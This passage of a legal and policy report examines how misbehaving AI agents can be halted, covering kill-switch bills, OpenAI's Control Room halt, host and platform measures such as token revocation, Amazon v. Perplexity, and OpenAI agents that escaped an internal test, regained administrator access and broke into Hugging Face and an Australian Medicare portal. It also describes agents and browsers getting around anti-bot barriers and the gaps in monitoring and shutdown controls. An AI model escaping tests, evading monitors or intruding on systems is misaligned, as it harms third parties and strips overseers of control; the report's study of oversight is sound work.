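When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or switching dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. This switch might keep a hospital's software working during a shutdown, but it could also restart the recruitment agent on an older model while the overseer was trying to find out what the agent had left running.

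The Secretary can order a halt after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents are of four kinds: sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario".

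The fourth is much broader than the second. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and one of the bill's examples is disobeying instructions in a high-stakes context. It sets no minimum level of harm. If the recruitment agent kept buying €250 adverts after the firm had told it to stop, a lawyer could argue that this was loss of control. The requirement that any order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident would prevent an absurd result.

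In another respect, the definition may be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI could have argued that no covered incident had taken place. A counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

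A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its telemetry, confirm compliance, and notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it may affect them. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and it fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher maximum, a company that had only just reached the revenue threshold would owe a year's qualifying revenue after 25 days.

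An order to the model provider to stop inference would not affect the recruitment agent's queued emails, card payments or hourly posts, because all four capabilities concern the covered technology and none extends to an account at an outside service. The notice would still be useful, because a firm that learns its agent has lost its model has a reason to check its email queue. However, the model provider cannot tell the firm what is in that queue. Under the bill, only the company under the order may appeal, so a customer whose hiring had stopped could not.

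### California's proposals

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have imposed a shutdown duty on AI developers. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began to train a covered model. According to Perez, a full shutdown covered the training run, the model itself, and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill would have placed a similar duty on operators of computing clusters.

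The word "controlled" would have limited the effect on agents. If the recruitment vendor had adapted a copy of an openly released model and run it on its own servers, the original developer's full shutdown would not have included that copy. If the vendor had instead bought access to the model from the developer, the shutdown would have ended the agent's access to it.

California Governor Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, directed a state agency to report within two months on whether amendments to the state's AI safety laws were feasible and likely to work. One possible amendment would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with ongoing checks by an independent organisation that the switch worked. The order did not itself require any company to build anything.

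The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the report recommends that companies develop verified shutdown protocols for their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, says the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Large developers would also have to show that they could shut their models down.

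The report would shorten the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, with 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). A state that hears of an incident after two weeks will probably have little left to stop, so the shorter deadline may matter as much as the shutdown power. It would still be too long for an agent like the recruitment firm's, which might send every email in its queue within minutes.

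Newsweek describes a power to shut down rogue agents, whereas the governor's summary refers to companies shutting down their models. These are different events for a deployer, because shutting down a model leaves every agent program running. Newsweek also reports that the proposal involves several layers of intervention, not a simple on-off switch. The bill will determine whether any layer extends beyond the model. Legislators can introduce one from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

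Almost none of these proposals specify when a stopped system may restart. One exception was the PAUSE Act, a California bill on companion chatbots that also failed to become law. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator reviewed the message and decided what to do. A comparable rule for agents might forbid a restart until someone had checked the email queue and the stored tasks.

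### The June 2026 directive

The United States government has already caused two models to be shut down worldwide without using any of these laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days after the Fable release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The order was an export control, a rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

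The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It then trained a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block the bypass. Access returned in stages and was global again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

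There is little public evidence about how the withdrawal affected customers, and even less about how it affected agents running on the two models. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article for British businesses, says the withdrawal cut off the UK "without any warning". The damage may have been modest, because Fable had been public for only three days, too short for many firms to have come to depend on it, and the directive did not affect Anthropic's other models. Suddenly halting a model that businesses had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

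After such a withdrawal, an agent in the middle of a task will find that its next request to the model fails. Depending on how the vendor wrote the agent program, it may then stop and alert somebody, keep retrying, or switch to a substitute model. Switching keeps the customer's work going, but the substitute may never have been tried on that work.

### The case for kill-switch laws and the objections

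The sponsors of H.R. 9917 argue that kill switches are necessary because "AI systems can go rogue" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026, which criticizes their argument). The Hugging Face attack gives the sponsors some support. In August 2026 OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote, as quoted in Newsweek, that capable agents can now "work around technical controls". A developer that has lost control of its agents, or is slow to admit it, is a poor choice as the only party able to order a halt.

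The same attack also shows a limit of the sponsors' remedy. An emergency order must be addressed to a company, and OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents, so on the first day the Secretary would not have known which company to name. Hugging Face could act at once because it was defending its own systems and did not need to know where the attack came from.

The headline of the Examiner's opinion piece goes further, claiming that a kill switch would cause a catastrophe. That is hard to accept as a general claim, but it is reasonable to worry that a shutdown could itself cause harm. SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 both reflect this worry by mentioning critical infrastructure. A mistaken shutdown would do more harm as more companies come to rely on a few models.

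*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when a shutdown would be justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first question by giving the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If California adopted its own shutdown power, however, the same companies could receive conflicting state and federal orders about whether a model should be running.

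The bill is clearer than current practice about when a halt is justified, though it defines loss of control loosely. The June directive would probably have failed the bill's test, because a person getting past a model's safeguards is not sabotage of a shutdown, concealment by the system or a mass-casualty event, and is not obviously a loss of control. But passing the bill would not prevent the government from using export controls again. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June episode proves the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. That weakens the objection to legislating at all, because officials can already force a halt, and a statute could at least require them to make a finding, notify users and answer an appeal.

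For agents, Klaassen and Frazier's objection is strongest on the question of what the switch shuts off. When only one agent has failed, three of the bill's four capabilities would still cut off output or access for many customers. The fourth, suspending a single account, would cut the recruitment agent off from its model and leave other customers' agents working, if the model provider could tell which account belonged to the failing agent. But if the vendor served all its customers through one account, suspending it would cut all their agents off from that model.

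## Cutting off the model or the servers

A model provider can suspend an account without a government order, because its contract with the customer normally allows it. The cloud company that hosts the agent program (the host) usually has a similar right to suspend the server. Neither can remove the emails waiting in the recruitment firm's queue, and the agent program can often switch to another model or server.

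### When the model stops answering

Suppose the model provider suspends the account at 10:00, while the recruitment agent is buying adverts. The program sends its next request and gets an error code instead of an instruction.

When a request to the model fails, the simplest programs stop and alert someone, but many retry first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's software libraries for calling their models repeat a failed request twice by default if the cause looks temporary, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server. They don't repeat a request that the provider refused for lack of permission, so a suspension normally causes an immediate failure. But vendors can write their own retry rules, and a program that treats every error as temporary could keep calling for hours and resume work as soon as the suspension ended, before anyone had found out what went wrong.

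Other programs switch to another company's model and give it the same task record and tools. Because the program holds the credentials, the job board can't detect the switch. Switching may be harmless if the fault lay in the first model. But if it lay in the firm's instructions, or in a task record that omits the adverts already bought, the new model will probably make the same mistake.

The program may also have tasks left that it can finish without the model. One reply from a model can contain several tool requests. If the last reply before 10:00 contained requests for five adverts at €250 each and the program had placed two of them, it could still place the other three, at a cost of €750. An agent that can run code may also have written and started a script that emails each candidate on a list, and cutting off the model would not stop that script.

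### What the contracts allow

Suspension clauses are broad. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believed that its services were at risk or that the customer was breaking its usage rules, and required only reasonable efforts to give notice. Amazon Web Services' 2025 customer agreement let Amazon suspend access as soon as it gave notice if a customer's use posed a security risk to Amazon or anyone else.

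The model provider notifies the account holder of a suspension. If the account holder is the vendor, the recruitment firm may find out only when the agent stops working, or may never find out if the program switches to another model.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some business customers are asking AI vendors for contract clauses that work like a kill switch. These customers can't shut the software down themselves because it no longer runs on their own premises. Larger companies also don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI feature in a product they already use. Bhargava advises customers to decide beforehand when to slow a system down and when to stop it, so that they don't needlessly disable technology they have paid for.

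A clause that only let the recruitment firm demand a shutdown would be of limited use. The firm would also need the vendor to report any loss of access to the model immediately, ask before switching to a substitute, and provide a list of pending actions.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. The figure applies to OpenAI's own research jobs, not to agents that its customers run.

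The halt depends on a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system connects "every research inference workload", meaning every research job that draws output from a model, including data processing and agents run for training or evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes a narrower scope, in which the system covers all research jobs on frontier models and other research jobs are still being added. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate stages. A Japanese report on that statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), also describes the 35-second halt as a measure for research jobs.

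According to 凤凰网, monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in a job. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the servers check whether it still has permission, and refuse. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers until it is working again.

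Refusing by default is easier in research than in a commercial service. If Control Room has a fault, OpenAI loses some hours of research, but a fault in the same design in its commercial service could stop every customer's agent at once. 凤凰网 reports only OpenAI's statement that the more centralised design of its services for outside customers already lets the company take a model down and respond to emergencies.

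The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an internal test, the kind of job Control Room now covers, but OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to them. A faster switch would have helped only if monitoring had detected the problem sooner. Because Control Room acts on model output, it also cannot stop a program that an agent has already started on another company's machine.

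Perez found that the leading developers' policies don't cover stopping a model already in use. Control Room makes that finding partly out of date, because OpenAI has now built the capacity to do this for its research, although no law requires OpenAI to keep it.

### When the host stops the server

The host can stop the recruitment firm's server, delete it, or suspend the firm's whole account. The exact effects vary between hosts, but they usually follow this pattern:

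| Host's action | Agent program | Stored credentials | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the server | Halts in mid-task and loses whatever was only in memory | Stay on the disk and stay valid | Stay on the disk, up to the last entry saved |
| Deletes the server | Disappears from that machine | Any copy kept elsewhere still works | Lost, unless the firm stored them elsewhere |
| Suspends the account | Halts, along with everything else in the account | Out of the firm's reach, but still valid | Out of the firm's reach until the host restores access |

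The host can't cancel the agent's credentials for outside services because it didn't issue them. The email service issued the password or key for the email account, and only the email service or the firm can revoke it. The agent's access token stays valid until 10:45, whatever the host does to the server at 10:00.

Suspending the account is the most thorough of the three actions, but it can make the firm's cleanup harder. If the hourly posting task's identifier is recorded only in the suspended account, the firm must wait for the host or log in to the job board to find the task.

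Restarting the program can be easy, and sometimes it happens without anyone intending it. Many companies use software that detects a failed server and starts a replacement, which would undo a stop within minutes if the host had halted only one machine. An engineer at the firm might also see an outage and restart the agent, not knowing that someone had stopped it on purpose. If the host has suspended the whole account, the firm can run the program at another cloud company as long as it has kept a copy of the code and the credentials somewhere else, as most firms do.

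A restarted program may also repeat work. If the first copy paid €250 for an advert but halted before recording the payment, the second copy will treat the task as unfinished and may pay again.

### What EU law requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all hosting companies, including cloud providers, since February 2024. It was written with illegal posts, goods and files in mind. Article 6 protects a host from liability for what its customers store, provided that it does not know of illegal activity or content and quickly removes or blocks the content once it does. Under Article 16, hosts must give anyone a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor customers.

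These rules cover a misbehaving agent only in some cases. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks the law in itself or through its connection with an activity. Buying the same advert nine times breaks no law. If the agent rejects job applicants because of their age, the discrimination is illegal, but the host stores ordinary recruitment software and the email service stores the rejection letters.

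The Act applies much more clearly to an agent that breaks into other companies' systems. Attack tools and stolen data on a rented server are information connected with an illegal activity, and a host that ignored a precise report about them could lose its protection. But the Act calls for removing information or blocking access to it, while the danger comes from a running program. In practice the host would probably shut down the server under its own terms, without having to decide whether a running agent counts as content.

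If a host suspends a service because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, Article 17 requires the host to give the customer a statement of reasons. The recruitment firm should therefore at least learn why its server has gone down. Article 9 sets conditions for orders from public authorities to act against illegal content, but the power to issue those orders has to come from another law.

### American proposals on cloud companies

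The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would let the department prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025, and by then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the AI training requirement.

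Even in its final form, the rule would do little to stop an agent. If the recruitment firm is European and rents its server from an American company, the host would have to know who the firm is. That would speed up contact in an emergency, but the host would have no duty to monitor or halt the agent. The reporting duty would not apply either, because the firm is running an agent and not training a model.

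SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to imposing a stop duty on hosts. It covered operators of computing clusters, defined as networked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second, or tens of thousands of the best AI chips of the time. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all resources used to train or operate models under that customer's control.

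This duty would have applied at the model's servers, and only to the largest users. The recruitment agent's program needs very little computing power because the model runs elsewhere, so the company renting out the program's server would have had no shutdown duty. Under the bill, stopping the program by cutting off the model would also have cut off everyone else using that model on the same cluster.

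### Does any law cover servers, hardware or power?

Perez concludes that no instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the hardware beneath them or the power supply. The claim largely holds for the forty AI instruments he surveyed, since none names any of the three as something to be halted.

South Korea's Informatization Act is a possible exception. Its article on emergency shutdowns never mentions servers, as Perez points out, but it applies to "intelligent information technology", which the Act defines to include cloud computing. An agency could therefore arguably ask a cloud company to activate an emergency shutdown, if the company has one, to prevent imminent harm to life or body.

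US courts can order the seizure of servers under laws that are not specific to AI. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a federal court order against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. With the help of US marshals, it seized the network's control servers from hosting companies in seven cities. A court could presumably make a similar order against an agent that was attacking other companies. But Microsoft first had to investigate, identify the servers and persuade a judge, and an agent may finish its work long before a company can take those steps.

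Perez's claim is harder to dispute for hardware and power, because export controls don't affect chips already in use. Utilities can disconnect customers for safety or to protect the grid, but those grounds are unrelated to how an AI system behaves.

### The case against stopping agents at the host

A host usually knows little about what its customers' programs are doing. It can see how much computing power a server uses, how much data the server sends and where the data goes, but most of the content is encrypted. When the recruitment agent sends 400 rejection letters, the host sees a modest amount of traffic to an email service. It cannot tell whether the letters are fair or whether an AI system wrote them. A duty to stop misbehaving agents would therefore push hosts either to inspect their customers' work far more closely or to act on complaints they cannot check.

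A mistaken suspension could do serious harm because it can take down services that have nothing to do with the agent. The recruitment firm may keep its payroll and website in the same cloud account as the agent. Perez notes that what looks like one server may share its hardware with others, so switching off the physical machine could also cut off other companies. A recital of the Digital Services Act similarly recommends sending orders to the company that can act against the specific illegal item, to limit the effect on lawful material.

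These objections are strong against making the host act first, but weaker when nobody else will act. If an agent is attacking other systems and its deployer does not answer, the host may be the only company that can stop the program, and the victim's report may contain all the evidence the host needs. The host also controls the server from outside, so it does not need the agent's cooperation.

A host can sometimes do less damage by blocking the server's outgoing connections instead of switching the machine off. New requests then fail, but the logs and the contents of memory survive, and the firm's other servers keep working. The block also stops the agent program from sending cancellations, so the firm would have to log in to the email service and the job board to delete the 340 queued letters and the hourly posting task.

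## Platforms that block an agent

An outside service can stop an agent by refusing its requests, without touching the agent program, the model or the server. The job board in the recruitment example can reject the program's requests, delete its stored task or suspend the firm's account. The law usually allows the board to do this but rarely requires it to, even if the firm asks.

### How an outside service shuts an agent out

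The board first has to notice the agent. If the agent connects through the board's official interface, its credential shows which customer and which software are calling. An agent that works through a web browser looks much more like a person. Platforms look for clues, such as an internet address in a data centre or a form filled in faster than anyone can type, and may show a puzzle when they are unsure. An agent running in its user's own browser on a home connection gives few of these clues.

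Often the job board doesn't need to know whether it is dealing with an agent, a simple script or a careless employee, because a limit on purchases per account applies equally to all three. If the twelve adverts that the recruitment agent bought were identical, a limit of three identical adverts per account would have saved the firm €2,250.

Once the board decides to act, it has several measures available:

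| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests from the program's internet address | Requests from that server | The same program on another server; stored tasks |
| Revoking the access token | Requests that use the token, at once or when it expires | Logged-in browser sessions; stored tasks |
| Closing the session | Use of the site through a logged-in browser | New logins with the same password; stored tasks |
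| Cancelling the hourly task | Further scheduled posts | New tasks, if the agent still has access |
| Suspending the account | Normally all new activity | Adverts already published, unless the board removes them |

Suspending the account is the most thorough measure, but it may also lock out the overseer, who needs it to see what the agent has done. A board that wanted to help the firm would cancel the task and revoke the agent's access but leave the firm's own login working.

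### Revoking a token

Many services give outside software access through OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder approve a program once without giving it a password. The service then issues tokens to the program, usually an access token and a refresh token. The program sends the access token with every request, and that token often lasts about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the program uses it only to get new access tokens.

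RFC 7009 (2013), a technical standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, explains how a program can cancel these tokens. The program sends the token to a dedicated address at the service and proves its identity. The service checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates the token.

Suppose the token that expires at 10:45 is for the job board, and the vendor revokes it at 10:05. Some access tokens are only reference numbers, which the board's servers look up in a central record whenever a request arrives. If the token is of this kind, the next request after 10:05 fails.

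Other tokens are self-contained. They list the program's permissions and their own expiry time, and carry a digital signature. A server can check the signature and expiry time without looking anything up, which is fast and suits a large platform. But unless the board has another way to alert its servers, they will keep accepting the revoked token until it expires at 10:45, and a second copy of the agent program could buy €250 adverts for another 40 minutes.

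RFC 7009 mentions two remedies for this problem, short-lived tokens and messages that tell the servers about a revocation. Microsoft uses such messages in its cloud services, and its documentation allows for a delay of up to 15 minutes.

Revoking only the access token may achieve little, because the standard lets the service keep the refresh token valid. The program can then use the refresh token to get a new access token at 10:06 and continue well past 10:45. Revoking the refresh token is better. Services that follow the standard must support this, and should also cancel the related access tokens if they can revoke them.

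The service sends the same success code whether it has cancelled a working token or received one it doesn't recognise, so a mistyped token can produce a success message while the real one still works. Only the program that received the token can cancel it this way. If the firm has already shut that program down, someone must remove its access by hand, usually on an account page that lists connected apps.

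None of this affects the hourly posting task. The board checked the agent's token when the agent created the task, and it needs no token to publish the later adverts. Some services delete a program's stored tasks when the customer withdraws approval, but RFC 7009 covers only tokens, so it does not require them to. The firm must find the task and delete it separately.

### How agents identify themselves

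Websites traditionally identify visiting software by a line of text that the software supplies, which anyone can falsify. Signed requests are harder to fake. In Web Bot Auth, a protocol that builds on a 2024 standard for signing web messages, the agent's operator publishes a public key at its own web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and adds a time limit so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The platform then fetches the public key and checks the signature.

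By the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, was checking such signatures. Amazon Web Services had added support for both. But Staufer and colleagues found that most of the thirty agents in their index did not disclose by default that they were AI, and that some were designed to get past anti-bot defences.

A signature identifies whoever holds the key, typically the vendor. The job board could not learn from it which of the vendor's customers had sent a request, or whom to contact about it. If each agent had its own identifier, the board could block one firm's agent without blocking the vendor's other customers. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in 2025, gives an agent its own entry in a company's user directory, so an administrator can disable the agent without disabling an employee's account. This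 helps mainly within systems that use the directory, and a job board not connected to it would not see the entry. Some researchers want to make agent identifiers compulsory.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A platform can normally block an agent from its servers and restrict automated access in its terms. It is less clear when a platform can get a court to order the agent's maker to keep the agent off the platform. Amazon sought such an order against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users.

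Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025. According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), it relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both of which prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day that got around it. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it had both commercial and security reasons to keep Comet out.

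In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. The judge refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal, but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court to do so.

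On appeal, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws, according to Konnath's *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (2026). The Ninth Circuit disagreed and lifted the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the federal law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

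The court reversed the injunction mainly because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the opinion, which describes how the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The assistant depends on the user's direction and cannot operate wholly independently. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the court also found that the possible harm to Amazon did not justify an injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

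Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction and did not finally decide Amazon's claims.

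The decision does not require Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still try to detect and refuse the assistant, or suspend customers who break its terms. But for now, it cannot use these two laws to get a court order enforcing that refusal against Perplexity. An order against an agent's maker could stop the agent on a platform for every user at once. Without one, the platform has to find and block the agent again each time the maker changes it.

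The ruling may not protect every agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts before it. Comet's assistant works through the user's computer, but the recruitment agent runs on a rented server and may work for hours without direction. A court could find that the recruitment firm still accesses the job board, because the agent uses the firm's account for the firm's purposes. In that case, if the board suspended the account and the agent kept getting in, the firm would probably face more legal risk than its vendor.

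### Limits on blocking in EU law

EU law lets a platform block an agent quickly, but often requires it to explain the block and hear complaints. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a job board, like a cloud host, must give reasons for a block only when it objects to information the customer supplied. It must give them by the time the block takes effect, so the duty does not delay an urgent stop.

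If the job board deleted the agent's hourly adverts as spam, it would owe the firm an explanation. If it refused the agent's requests only because a program had sent them, it could argue that Article 17 does not apply because it was objecting to the method of access, not to any information.

Articles 20 and 21 add a free complaints procedure, open for at least six months, and access to an out-of-court dispute body. Staff must be involved in deciding complaints. These articles cover online platforms, which spread users' information to the public, so they apply to a job board but not to an ordinary email service. They exempt most small companies.

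The older Platform-to-Business Regulation gives more protection to businesses that sell to consumers through an online marketplace or similar service. Under Article 4, the marketplace must give its reasons by the time it restricts or suspends a seller, and must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. The notice period has exceptions, including for sellers that repeatedly break the terms. A marketplace facing a runaway agent should therefore suspend the account first and decide later whether to close it. The regulation would protect a shop whose agent manages its listings, but probably not an employer advertising jobs, because a vacancy is not a product or service offered to consumers.

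In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation, because newer laws cover much of the same ground. The proposal would keep Article 4 and the regulation's complaints procedure until the end of 2032.

A general ban on agents by one of the largest platforms, which the Digital Markets Act calls gatekeepers, could also conflict with Article 6(9) of that Act. The article requires gatekeepers to give users, and third parties that users authorise, continuous access to the data the users have generated. An agent's vendor could be such a third party. But the article covers only access to data, so it would not entitle an agent to place orders.

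### When the deployer asks for a stop

Neither the EU AI Act nor the Digital Services Act has a general rule requiring an outside service to stop an agent when its deployer asks. Reporting the agent's work as illegal content seldom helps, because unwanted adverts and unfinished tasks are usually legal. The deployer mostly depends on its contract with the service and on any cancellation functions the service provides.

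Data protection law gives the firm a better argument against the email service. A business email service usually handles candidates' data on the firm's behalf. When it does, Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation says the contract must require the service to process personal data only on the firm's documented instructions. The 340 queued letters contain candidates' names and addresses. If the firm tells the service not to send them and it sends them anyway, it has arguably processed the data against the firm's instructions.

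This argument may not help in time, because Article 28 sets no deadline for carrying out an instruction and the queue may empty within minutes. Contracts also often define an instruction as something the customer does through the service's own controls, so an urgent phone call may not count. The argument is of little use against the job board, because the hourly adverts contain no candidates' data.

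A broader duty would need safeguards against false requests, because someone impersonating the firm could otherwise halt its hiring with one message. The service could check the request against the account's registered contacts. A pause that keeps the letters in the queue would also do little harm if the request was false.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and Hugging Face's systems. The affected organisations had not chosen to use the agents and had no deployer to call. Hugging Face detected and removed the agents, but the Australian agency learned of the intrusion from OpenAI almost three months later.

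The dates below come mainly from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Affected side notices | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
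| OpenAI finds that its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI informs the affected side | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the break-in | 16 July | 23 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software repository, OpenAI took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to exchange messages and reached the internet.

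Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by an autonomous agent system without knowing which model powered it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws used in the attack, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, and informed law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so they used an openly available model on their own servers. Perez points out that the stop depended on a private company's own defences and not on any dedicated AI law.

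On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at another company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and it told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. The companies could connect the two cases by comparing this evidence.

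Hugging Face's measures protected only its own platform, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts at four other services. Inside OpenAI, agents running on a different model found key material left by earlier agents and used it on 19 July to regain administrator access. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

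On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

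OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. The team emailed Services Australia four weeks later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's security team found the email the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

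Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Albanese also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, and that the agents may have affected three other government systems. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

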